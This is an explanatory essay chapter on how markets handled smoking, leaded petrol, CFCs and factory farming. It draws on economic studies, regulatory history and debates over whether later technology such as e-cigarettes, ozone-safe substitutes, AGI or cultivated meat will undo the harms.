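Some economists doubt that smokers were making a mistake they needed protection from. In *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (1990), Kip Viscusi analysed a 1985 survey that asked 3,119 Americans how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43, and the average among smokers was 37. Viscusi put the true figure at 5 to 10. He argued that if smokers overestimate the risk and smoke anyway, they presumably think smoking is worth it.

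This is good evidence that smokers of the 1980s had heard of the danger. We can learn little from it about people who started in the 1940s, because by 1985 Americans had lived with warnings on cigarette packs for nearly twenty years. Lung cancer is also only part of the harm. Doll and colleagues estimated that smoking eventually kills at least half of those who never stop. Viscusi later asked about deaths from all causes and again concluded that people overestimated the risk, but he used a lower figure for the true risk than Doll and colleagues did.

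The psychologist Paul Slovic objected that people can give a high estimate of the risk to 100 strangers without applying it to themselves. Young smokers in his surveys often thought the first few years would do them little harm, because they expected to stop before the danger became serious. Most were wrong about stopping. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, cite a survey in which 56% of high-school seniors who smoked said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then.

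Gruber and Köszegi explain such failures by supposing that people give extra weight to the present. Suppose, with invented numbers, that quitting causes a smoker 100 units of misery and prevents 150 units of later harm, and that she counts anything in the future at 60% of its value. If she quits today, the misery counts in full and the benefit counts as 90, so she keeps smoking. If she plans to quit next month, both lie in the future, and she compares 60 units of misery with 90 of benefit. She therefore sincerely plans to quit, but when next month comes, the misery again counts in full, so she may never quit even if she knows the risks exactly.

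*The near-universal experience of regret among smokers in four countries* (Fong et al., 2004) found that about 90% of smokers said they would not have started if they had their lives over again. Regret is easy to express in a survey, so *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) provides stronger evidence. If smokers are smoking exactly as much as they want to, a tax should make them worse off. In American and Canadian data, people who were likely to smoke reported being happier after taxes rose, which makes sense if the tax helped them smoke less after they had failed to do so alone.

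The argument that smokers choose freely is weakest for the young. Nearly nine in ten Americans who smoke daily as adults first tried a cigarette by the age of 18, and the judge in the Philip Morris case found that the companies sought young people as "replacement smokers". A fifteen-year-old may well know that smoking causes cancer, but has little idea what it will be like to try to quit at forty.

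### Filters and "light" cigarettes

When smokers grew worried in the 1950s, the companies sold them filters. The filter was a technological fix, an invention meant to remove a social problem without changing the institutions behind it. Filter cigarettes rose from about 1% of American sales in 1950 to about half by 1960. Lorillard's Kent, an early filter brand, had asbestos in its filter until 1956.

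Next came "light" cigarettes, many of which had tiny holes in the filter that diluted the smoke with air, so a testing machine recorded less tar and nicotine. A smoker who wants a certain dose of nicotine can take bigger puffs, smoke more cigarettes or cover the holes with fingers or lips. According to the findings in the Philip Morris case, the companies had known for decades that filtered and low-tar cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce the risk. They still promoted these cigarettes as less harmful, which discouraged some smokers from quitting.

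Harris and colleagues (2004), in *Cigarette tar yields in relation to mortality from lung cancer*, used six years of follow-up data on more than 900,000 American adults. Smokers of very low-tar, low-tar and medium-tar filter cigarettes had much the same risk of dying from lung cancer. Smokers of unfiltered high-tar brands had a higher risk, so switching from those brands may have helped a little. The Surgeon General's 2014 report concluded that changes in cigarette design since the 1950s had increased smokers' risk of adenocarcinoma, a cancer that often forms deep in the lung. The report identified ventilated filters as a possible reason but did not determine which changes were responsible.

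Buyers were asking for safer cigarettes, and firms responded with ones that seemed safer. Smokers could taste the milder smoke immediately, but it would take decades to learn whether it prevented cancer.

### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes are a much better example of a helpful later invention. They heat a liquid containing nicotine instead of burning tobacco, and burning tobacco produces most of the toxic substances in smoke. In 2018 the US National Academies found conclusive evidence that smokers who switch completely reduce their exposure to many of these substances.

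*A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek et al., 2019) reports on 886 people at English stop-smoking services who were randomly assigned either e-cigarettes or nicotine-replacement products such as patches and gum. After a year, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the other group. However, 80% of those who had quit in the e-cigarette group were still vaping. Reviews of later trials also favour e-cigarettes for quitting.

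In Great Britain, vapers have outnumbered smokers since 2024. Critics feared that vaping would lead teenagers to cigarettes, and more than a quarter of American high-school students were vaping in 2019. By 2025, 5.2% of Americans aged 11 to 18 vaped and 1.4% smoked, according to Goodlede's *U.S. youth smoking hits historic low of 1.4%*, a summary of a federal survey. Vaping may have led some teenagers to smoke, but not enough to stop youth smoking from falling.

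E-cigarettes cannot explain most of the long decline in smoking. American smoking had fallen by 23 percentage points by 2010, before e-cigarettes were common, and has fallen by about 10 more since. Smoking is also at a record low in Australia, which restricts legal sales of vapes to pharmacies. The Australian National University's *Australia’s smoking rates hit historic low despite illicit tobacco concerns* (2026) reports that researchers there credit tobacco-control policies. Nobody yet knows what forty years of vaping does to the lungs. Evidence on toxic exposure makes it very likely that vaping is less harmful than smoking, but a cancer that develops as slowly as those Doll and Hill studied would barely have begun to appear.

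### What brought smoking down

*Tobacco Control and the Reduction in Smoking-Related Premature Deaths in the United States* (Holford et al., 2014) estimates that tobacco control prevented about 8 million early deaths between 1964 and 2012. It compares actual smoking with what would have happened if earlier patterns had continued, so the total includes both the effects of laws and the effects of people choosing to quit after learning that smoking was harmful. No study cleanly divides the decline in smoking among its causes, but there are estimates for particular measures.

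Information came first, and it worked through buyers' own caution, as the argument for leaving things to the market would predict. But it came from outside the market. Doll worked for Britain's publicly funded Medical Research Council, and the companies were paying to obscure the findings. Later campaigns also helped. Richardson cites estimates that a federal advertising series, *Tips from Former Smokers*, helped more than 1 million Americans quit. *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook* (Stobbe, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has since eliminated the campaign and the office that ran it.

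The effect of taxes is easier to measure, because governments raise them at different times. In rich countries, a price increase of 10% reduces cigarette consumption by about 4%. Taxes also deter smokers who already know the risks, because smokers pay the tax when they buy cigarettes, decades before the harm to their health appears.

Governments justified smoking bans mainly by the harm to other people, but the bans also changed smokers' behaviour. Fichtenberg and Glantz (2002), in *Effect of smoke-free workplaces on smoking behaviour*, reviewed 26 studies and found that completely smoke-free workplaces reduced the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points. Employees who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. Some of these employers may have had staff who were readier to quit anyway. Voluntary limits did less, and according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest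 is essential to progress*, British tobacco companies promoted voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels to head off binding rules, knowing that the agreements were ineffective.

Lawsuits took the longest to affect the industry. Smokers began suing in 1954, but it took about forty years for litigation to have a deep effect, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. The companies made each case so expensive to bring that very few of the people they had harmed sued individually. State governments had more success. Their 1998 settlement restricted tobacco marketing and required the companies to pay the states billions of dollars a year. The companies promptly raised prices by about 45 cents a pack, so the settlement worked partly as another tax on smokers. Health advocates had hoped the money would support prevention, but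 the states did not keep up that spending.

The lawsuits also made the companies' internal papers public. In 2006, the judge in the Philip Morris case ordered the companies to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. They appealed and delayed, and the corrective advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

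## Leaded petrol and CFCs: harms that fell on everyone else

Smokers risked their own lungs, but nearly all of the damage from leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, fell on people other than the buyers. For the buyers, both products worked very well. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the work on both. Nielsen lists them among the inventions whose makers intended to help humanity. He adds that critics made little progress at the time because the benefits seemed so large and the harms were so easy to contest.

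### Engine knock and its cheap cure

In a petrol engine, a piston squeezes a mixture of fuel vapour and air, a spark lights it, and a flame spreads across the cylinder. The harder the piston squeezes, the more work the engine gets out of each gallon. But squeezing also heats the mixture, and if the last unburnt part gets hot enough, it explodes before the flame reaches it. The driver hears a metallic knock, the engine loses power, and severe knock can break a piston. In the early 1920s, knock kept carmakers from building more powerful and efficient engines.

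In December 1921 Midgley's group found that a little tetraethyl lead, an oily liquid, stopped engine knock. It breaks down in the hot cylinder into fine particles, which interrupt the chain reactions that make fuel explode early. Treating a gallon of petrol took about 3 cubic centimetres, or roughly one part in 1,300, and cost about a cent.

The driver's remaining problem was that the lead fouled spark plugs and valves. The makers solved this by adding a bromine compound, which turned the lead into a vapour that left through the exhaust and went into the street.

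Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924, five men died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the additive. Some of them had violent hallucinations before they died, and dozens more workers fell ill. Workers also died at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and Deepwater, New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned the fuel. The Ethyl company, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell it, suspended sales in May 1925.

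So far, visible harm had quickly stopped a product. But the concentrated liquid had killed these men, and Ethyl could make its factories safer without changing what came out of car exhausts.

The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference in Washington that same month. Frank Howard of Ethyl described the additive as a "gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Cumming appointed a committee, which examined 252 drivers and garage workers over several months and found no clear cases of lead poisoning. A study of grown men lasting only a few months was very unlikely to reveal a slow effect on small children. In January 1926 the committee reported no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that wider use and longer exposure might produce different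 results, and it asked the government to continue the research with public money. The government left the research to industry, and Ethyl resumed sales.

Engine knock could already be prevented in other ways. Midgley himself had run cars on blends of petrol and alcohol and recommended them. Benzene, a by-product of coke ovens, also worked, and refiners could improve petrol by processing it further. But alcohol had to make up at least a tenth of the fuel, while a few drops of tetraethyl lead per litre were enough. General Motors could also patent the use of tetraethyl lead but not alcohol. The historian William Kovarik gives the patent a lot of weight, though lead's lower price might have been enough reason to choose it anyway.

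### Kehoe's threshold and Patterson's ice

For about forty years, much of the American research on lead came from Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser. Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont provided most of the funding for his laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe found lead in everyone he tested. He concluded that it was a natural part of the human body, that people excreted what they took in, and that it did no harm below about 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He also argued that critics should demonstrate harm before anyone restricted the product, a rule that favoured the industry because it paid for most of the studies.

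Kehoe's reasoning depended on a comparison group with no unusual exposure to lead. His group included Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic but ate from lead-glazed pottery.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across the problem while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the air, the glassware and people's hair kept contaminating his samples, so he had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory. Later he and a colleague found much more lead near the surface of the ocean than in deep water, as one would expect if most of it had fallen from the air recently.

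In a 1965 paper, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*, Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had measured typical levels and called them natural. Patterson and his colleagues then analysed old layers of Greenland ice and reported in 1969 that lead had risen more than 200-fold between 800 BC and 1965, most steeply after 1940. Patterson lost research funding from the American Petroleum Institute and the US Public Health Service after he took up the subject.

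### What the lead did to children

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how many IQ points Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead. They used blood samples that a national health survey took from 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. Comparable national data don't exist for earlier years, so they estimated children's blood lead back to 1940 from sales of leaded petrol, based on how closely the two had tracked each other between 1976 and 1993. They then converted blood lead into lost IQ points using an earlier analysis that pooled studies of children in several countries.

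Americans lost a total of 824 million IQ points to lead exposure, or 2.6 per person. Those born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each. As children, nearly all of them had more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level that called for medical follow-up in 2015, and about 7% had more than 30.

The estimate covers lead from all sources, including paint and pipes, although petrol was the largest from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The figures for children born before the mid-1970s, including the group with the greatest loss, are projections. The total could be quite wrong without changing the overall conclusion. A loss of 5.9 points is very hard for a parent to notice, because the child seems ordinary and the neighbours' children have lost about as much.

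### Why no driver had reason to stop

Even a parent who knew all of this would have had almost no selfish reason to switch to unleaded petrol. Suppose a family with a baby in the late 1960s considers switching for five years. Their car burns 700 gallons a year, and unleaded costs two cents more per gallon, so switching would cost them $70 over the five years.

About 100 million motor vehicles were on American roads. If all of them contributed equally to a child's exposure, a family that stopped using leaded petrol in its one car would reduce its child's loss from 5.9 IQ points to 5.89999994. If a point is worth $10,000 in lifetime earnings, the family would spend $70 to raise the child's earnings by less than a tenth of a cent.

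| Who stops using leaded petrol | Cost to this family | Gain to its child |
|---|---|---|
| This family only | $70 | less than $0.01 |
| Every driver | $70 | about $59,000 |

The total harm this one car does to all children is much larger. The 20.8 million Americans born between 1966 and 1970 lost about 123 million IQ points. That is 1.2 points per vehicle, worth about $12,000. The family saves $70 by doing about $12,000 of damage to strangers, and millions of other families do the same.

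The price difference, the fuel use and the value of an IQ point are round assumptions. The calculation also counts all of the lead as coming from petrol and leaves out the higher concentration of exhaust near the road where a car drives. But even if the family's own car contributed a thousand times more than an equal share to its child's lead exposure, the family would gain only about 60 cents by giving up leaded petrol while everyone else kept using it.

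Drivers could buy unleaded petrol in parts of the eastern United States, where the oil company Amoco sold it for decades. Amoco promoted it mainly as better for the engine.

### Getting the lead out

The move away from leaded petrol began with rules on other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut exhaust fumes sharply, and from the 1975 models onwards most did so by fitting catalytic converters. Lead coats the catalyst and ruins it, so the new cars needed unleaded fuel, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required large filling stations to sell it. Carmakers now had a commercial reason to want lead removed from petrol. General Motors had already sold its share of Ethyl, which made the lead additive, in 1962.

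The EPA also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in ordinary petrol because of the danger to health. Ethyl sued and lost in 1976. Average blood lead among Americans fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales.

EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than one in ten drivers whose cars required unleaded petrol were using leaded, which was a few cents cheaper per gallon. The lead destroyed their cars' catalytic converters, which mostly protected other people's lungs.

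In 1985 the EPA published a cost-benefit study, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, on cutting the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.1. Its estimates for 1986 were:

| Effect of the stricter limit | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
| Less car maintenance | 914 |
| Children's health and schooling | 600 |
| Less of other air pollutants | 222 |
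| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |

The rule's net benefit was about $7.2 billion. The evidence on blood pressure was new and disputed, but without it the net benefit was still about $1.3 billion. The figure for children covered only medical treatment and extra teaching for those with high blood lead, so it left out most of the loss that McFarland and colleagues later estimated.

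By the 1980s, drivers as a group would have gained from switching to unleaded petrol even if they gave no weight to the harm to children, because the savings on maintenance and fuel alone exceeded the extra cost of refining. But drivers could easily see the few cents they saved at the pump by buying leaded petrol, while the corroded exhaust pipe came later and nothing linked it to the fuel. Part of the failure was therefore an internality, a cost that buyers impose on themselves without taking it into account.

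The EPA adopted the stricter limit and let refiners trade lead allowances for a time. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first sale. Many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

### A refrigerant that was safe in the kitchen

Refrigerators of the 1920s used poisonous gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, some of which can burn. Leaks killed people in their homes, including several in Chicago in the late 1920s. In 1928 Midgley and his colleagues identified a CFC that cooled well, did not burn and was practically non-toxic. When he presented it to the American Chemical Society in 1930, he inhaled some and blew out a candle with it.

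Buyers faced the danger in their own kitchens, and a firm made money by removing it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronics as well. By the early 1970s a large part of American CFC production went into spray cans, where the gas pushed out deodorant or hairspray and escaped straight into the air.

CFCs are safe in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything, and for the same reason they last long enough to reach the ozone layer. The damage happens in steps:

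1. The gas escapes. Rain does not wash it out, and nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so over several years air currents carry it into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits the molecule and releases a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.
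5. The chlorine atom is free again and attacks more ozone. One atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that keeps it inactive.

Chlorine destroys much more of the ozone over Antarctica. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps extremely cold air in which thin clouds form. Reactions on the cloud particles turn inactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight easily breaks apart, so ozone disappears rapidly when the sun returns in spring.

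With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office for the ozone treaties, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the results. These harms affect people everywhere, including those who don't own a refrigerator.

### Spray cans and the consumers who gave them up

James Lovelock, a British scientist, found CFCs in the air far from any factory, in amounts that suggested most of the CFCs ever released were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would end up. In June 1974 they described in the journal *Nature* how chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. They predicted serious ozone loss if production continued, but nobody had yet observed any.

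Many Americans acted on the prediction alone. Consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The household products company Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. The market had already shrunk when the federal government banned CFC propellants for most purposes in 1978.

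The model of the selfish buyer does not predict this. One person's hairspray affects the ozone layer even less than one car affects a child's blood, so the reasoning about the family with the car should apply here too. But a roll-on deodorant or a pump spray did the same job for about the same money, and anyone could tell it apart from an aerosol on the shelf. People will evidently do some good for strangers when they give up almost nothing and know which product to avoid.

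Few people gave up their refrigerators or car air conditioners, which had no such easy replacement on sale. Consumers in most of Europe also kept buying CFC sprays. World production of the two main CFCs fell after 1974, but other uses grew, and by 1987 production was nearly back to its earlier peak. The boycott gained some time and made the American ban politically easy, but it did not put the industry on course to stop making CFCs.

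Organised consumers influenced some later choices. After a campaign, McDonald's announced in 1987 that it would stop using foam packaging made with CFCs. In the early 1990s Greenpeace helped a struggling East German manufacturer launch a refrigerator cooled by hydrocarbons, which do not harm ozone, and collected about 70,000 advance orders. Larger German firms soon followed. But by then governments had agreed to end CFC production, so every refrigerator maker needed a replacement.

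### DuPont changes its position

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health. It disputed the existing evidence and later helped lead an industry alliance against further controls. DuPont searched for substitutes in the late 1970s but largely stopped around 1981, when they looked likely to cost several times as much as CFCs and new regulation no longer seemed likely under President Reagan.

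In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted a loss that large, and its cause was still in dispute. In 1986 DuPont accepted the need for some international limits on CFCs. The company said it could have substitutes ready in about five years under the right conditions, but that neither the market nor government policy had yet given it reason to make them.

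Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify stopping production. On 15 March a large scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, where most of DuPont's customers lived. Nine days later the company announced it would stop making CFCs.

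Some writers explain this as commercial strategy. CFCs were a cheap commodity that brought in about 2% of DuPont's sales, and a ban would let a company with strong research sell a more expensive substitute. This explains DuPont's support for a treaty quite well, since a rule covering every producer would protect it from rivals who kept selling the old product. It explains less well why the company refused a full phase-out in early March and accepted one before the end of the month. The new evidence, and perhaps embarrassment over the 1975 promise, probably decided the timing.

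### Making the refusal safe

A country that stopped making CFCs on its own would lose business and still be harmed by other countries' CFCs. The Montreal Protocol therefore restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, so a company gained little by moving to one of them. Developing countries received extra time and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. In November 2026 governments agreed to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027–2029, more than half of it new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

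A country also differs from a driver in how much of the harm it bears itself. Sunstein reports an official American estimate that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. Even if the United States had been the only country to reduce CFCs, it would have gained more than $1 trillion. A country with hundreds of millions of people and a large share of the world's CFC use bears enough of the harm to have a selfish reason to act, which no owner of a spray can had.

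In 1990 governments went further and agreed to end CFC production, and in 1992 they brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. Every country has now ratified the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Products changed much faster than the atmosphere recovered. One common CFC survives in the atmosphere for more than a century, so most of what people released before the treaty continued to do damage after they stopped releasing it. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since peaking around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole.

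The size of the hole also depends on the weather, so a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA quotes the ozone scientist Paul Newman's estimate that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

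NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022), a report that two UN agencies sponsor every four years, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 across most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The 2026 edition, due in full at the end of the year, may revise those dates. If they hold, Antarctic ozone will have taken almost eighty years to recover after the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

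Without controls, the ozone loss would have been far worse. In 2009, Newman and colleagues published a simulation in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year, and two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The fifth condition of the argument about buyers, that people can still change the product afterwards, held for CFCs, but with much less time to spare than anyone knew in 1974.

### Did technology solve the problem, or did regulation?

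People who trust later inventions to repair the harm from earlier ones can point to both cases. Cars now run without lead, refrigerators run without CFCs, and hardly anybody had to give up driving or cold food. Without workable substitutes, governments would surely have found it much harder to ban either product. Substitutes also affected how strict the rules became. The United States banned CFC propellants early because spray makers could use cheap hydrocarbons, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol as replacements turned out to cost less than they had feared.

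But the inventions did not arrive or spread by themselves. Alcohol could have replaced lead before leaded petrol went on sale. In *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell (2003) found that as limits on lead grew stricter, more American refineries installed equipment that could raise the quality of petrol without lead, by rearranging its molecules. The limits made each gram of lead more expensive to use, which made the equipment worth buying.

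DuPont followed the same incentive, slowing its search for substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and speeding it up when governments began to negotiate. NOAA's 2022 assessment likewise credits the treaty's controls with stimulating the development of replacements. The ban on CFCs gave chemical companies a market for better substitutes, much as subsidies later did for solar power.

Some electronics manufacturers discovered that they could save money by cleaning circuit boards without CFCs, or by not cleaning them at all. They could have made the same saving before the Montreal Protocol, which suggests that firms don't always use the cheapest method available. Few engineers had any reason to look for alternatives while CFCs were cheap and legal.

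Better technology did not make CFCs obsolete. Some firms went back to them after substitutes had been on sale for about twenty years, and it took measurement and enforcement to stop them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas once common in insulating foam, had been rising again since about 2012. They traced at least half of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, where investigators found foam makers using the gas because it was cheaper. Emissions fell substantially after the discovery.

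Regulation also shaped which harms the substitutes avoided. Chemical companies first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which hardly damage it. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The original rules had rewarded companies for protecting ozone but not the climate. In 2016, governments agreed to reduce HFCs too, in the Kigali Amendment. The amendment is expected to prevent 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to NOAA's 2022 assessment.

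The treaty also exempts feedstocks, which are ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up in making other products. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would leak and that feedstock use would decline. Instead, use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6% of production. They estimate that if leakage continues at that rate, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about seven years later than it otherwise would.

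## Animal farming and the hope that a later invention will end it

In August 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*, asked Lewis Bollard what the point was of improving farms now. Bollard ran the farm animal welfare programme at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Patel assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most human work, would eventually arrive, and he asked whether campaigners were only making conditions more tolerable until AI solved the problem.

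His question raises the second claim in the argument for leaving things alone, that a later invention will remove the harm. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes the broadest version of this claim, that more technology can solve any material problem. The newsletter Slow Boring quotes the examples in his manifesto, which include electric lighting, indoor heating and air conditioning, and objects that each invention needs to be judged separately, since people also invented crack and cigarettes. Andreessen's examples also mostly helped whoever paid for them. A person who is cold will buy a heater, but chickens can't pay for better lives, and the people who eat them hardly suffer from how they lived.

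Bollard gave Patel two answers. First, technology has been making factory farming more intensive for a century, and the number of animals in it still grows by about 2% a year. Second, a better substitute would still face cultural and political barriers, because many people want "the real thing" and politicians can ban substitutes. He thinks AGI might produce a protein cheaper than chicken, but he doesn't consider that the most likely outcome.

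### What AGI would and would not change

A researcher who works on farmed animals went further than Bollard and asked whether anything found everywhere has ever disappeared within ten years. (CFCs nearly did in rich countries, but under a treaty.) The researcher expects AI to follow the path of nuclear power, which supplies only about 9% of the world's electricity after 70 years because a few accidents frightened people. Dozens or hundreds of deaths from AI could lead to similarly strict rules. If AI did make animal-free meat cheap, somebody would still have to persuade regulators, restaurants and hostile state governments to accept it. Even if AI were certain to end factory farming by 2035, ending it a day sooner would be worth the work.

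Another animal advocate replied that this picture is inconsistent because it combines an AI clever enough to solve the science of meat with farm lobbies and legislatures that carry on as they did in 2026. AGI could also campaign and draft policy better than people can. Either AI progress stalls, in which case ordinary campaigning matters as much as ever, or the world changes so much that present-day politics is a poor guide to it. In the second case, the advocate thinks, people who care about animals should try to influence what AI systems value and how safely companies build them.

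The reply is convincing about the inconsistency but gives less support to Patel's hope, because an AI that could end animal farming would also need a reason to do so. Its owners might ask it to, it might care about animals itself, or a substitute might become so cheap that farming would end even if nobody cared about animals. The advocate expects a civilisation with self-replicating machines to produce such a substitute easily. That may be right, but it does not address the years before such machines exist. Neither writer thinks the prospect of AGI is a reason to stop helping animals.

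### How technology changed the chicken

Farmers could not keep chickens indoors all year until the 1920s, when they learned to add vitamin D to the feed. In the late 1940s American researchers found that small doses of antibiotics made chicks grow faster. The drugs also held down infections in crowded sheds, which made larger flocks practical. But routine use breeds resistant bacteria, which can harm people. In 2006 the European Union ended the use of antibiotics to speed growth, and in 2017 the United States did the same for the drugs that matter most in human medicine.

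Breeding made chickens much heavier. In an experiment published in 2014, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta raised chickens from breeding lines of 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed, so the difference in weight must come from breeding. At eight weeks the birds weighed on average 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms.

According to Bollard, growth rates have risen fourfold since the 1950s, the price of chicken has halved and consumption has tripled. Patel pointed out that faster growth might be good for animals overall, since people get more meat from each bird. If chickens grow four times as fast and people eat three times as much chicken, then chickens spend roughly a quarter less time alive on farms in total. Total suffering would then have risen only if an average day in a chicken's life had become more than a third worse. If consumption tripled per person, total consumption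 would have risen by more than that because the population grew, which weakens the case for faster growth.

Bollard has no doubt that the birds' days became much worse. Many birds go lame or collapse under their own weight before they are eight weeks old. Breeding birds have to live longer, so farmers feed them about 30% of what they would choose to eat to stop them collapsing.

A dead or sick chicken costs the farmer money, so one might expect farmers to look after their birds for selfish reasons. They do, up to a point. Suppose a barn holds 20,000 chickens and 5% of them die, which leaves 19,000 to sell. If the farmer puts in 40,000 and 15% die, 34,000 are left. Deaths have risen from 1,000 to 6,000, but the farmer sells far more meat from the same building. (The numbers are invented, but Bollard describes the industry's model in these terms.)

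The industry has also tried to repair the damage. In a 1990s study, chickens bred for meat chose feed that contained a painkiller, which suggested that they were in chronic pain. Breeders responded by strengthening the birds' legs, but then found that stronger legs could carry more weight and bred heavier birds, which essentially undid the gain. A breeder that kept its birds lighter would have sold a less profitable chicken than its competitors. Bollard concludes that governments or large buyers need to set a minimum standard so that later breeding cannot undo the improvement. Danish producers have already switched to sturdier breeds that grow slightly more slowly and cost a little more.

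### Meat without the animal

Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells in tanks. Mark Post of Maastricht University presented the first cultivated burger, which cost €250,000, in 2013. Investment in companies making alternatives to animal protein peaked at more than $5 billion in 2021 and has since dried up, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). Bollard said in 2025 that cultivated meat was not on course to become cheaper than factory-farmed chicken. A chicken needs only about two kilograms of grain for each kilogram of meat, and the chicken industry has already removed almost every other expense.

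*Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic* (Friedrich, 2026) argues that the science is sound and that money and regulation are holding the industry back. The Dutch company Mosa Meat says it has cut its costs by a factor of 100,000 since Post's burger, which works out at about €8 a pound. Wildtype, which grows salmon, spends less than $10 a pound on inputs. An analyst who reviewed five companies' projections told Friedrich that all five could match or beat the cost of animal meat if they produced at commercial scale.

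These reductions are so large that it is hard to dismiss the technology. But the figures come from the companies or from people who want them to succeed, and the projections are for large factories that the companies cannot yet afford to build. Beef and salmon are also easier to match on price than chicken, which is much cheaper.

Even if cultivated meat becomes cheap, it may not replace farmed meat. *Lab-Grown Meat* (Brodsky, 2026) cites a study of 1,587 people in which 35% of the meat-eaters were unwilling even to taste it. People get used to new foods, so this share could fall quickly if cultivated meat became common, but bans on its sale make that harder. The US Food and Drug Administration first cleared a cultivated meat, Upside Foods' chicken, in November 2022. Florida banned the sale of all such meat in 2024, and Alabama, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas followed,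 according to WUSF's *Federal appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026).

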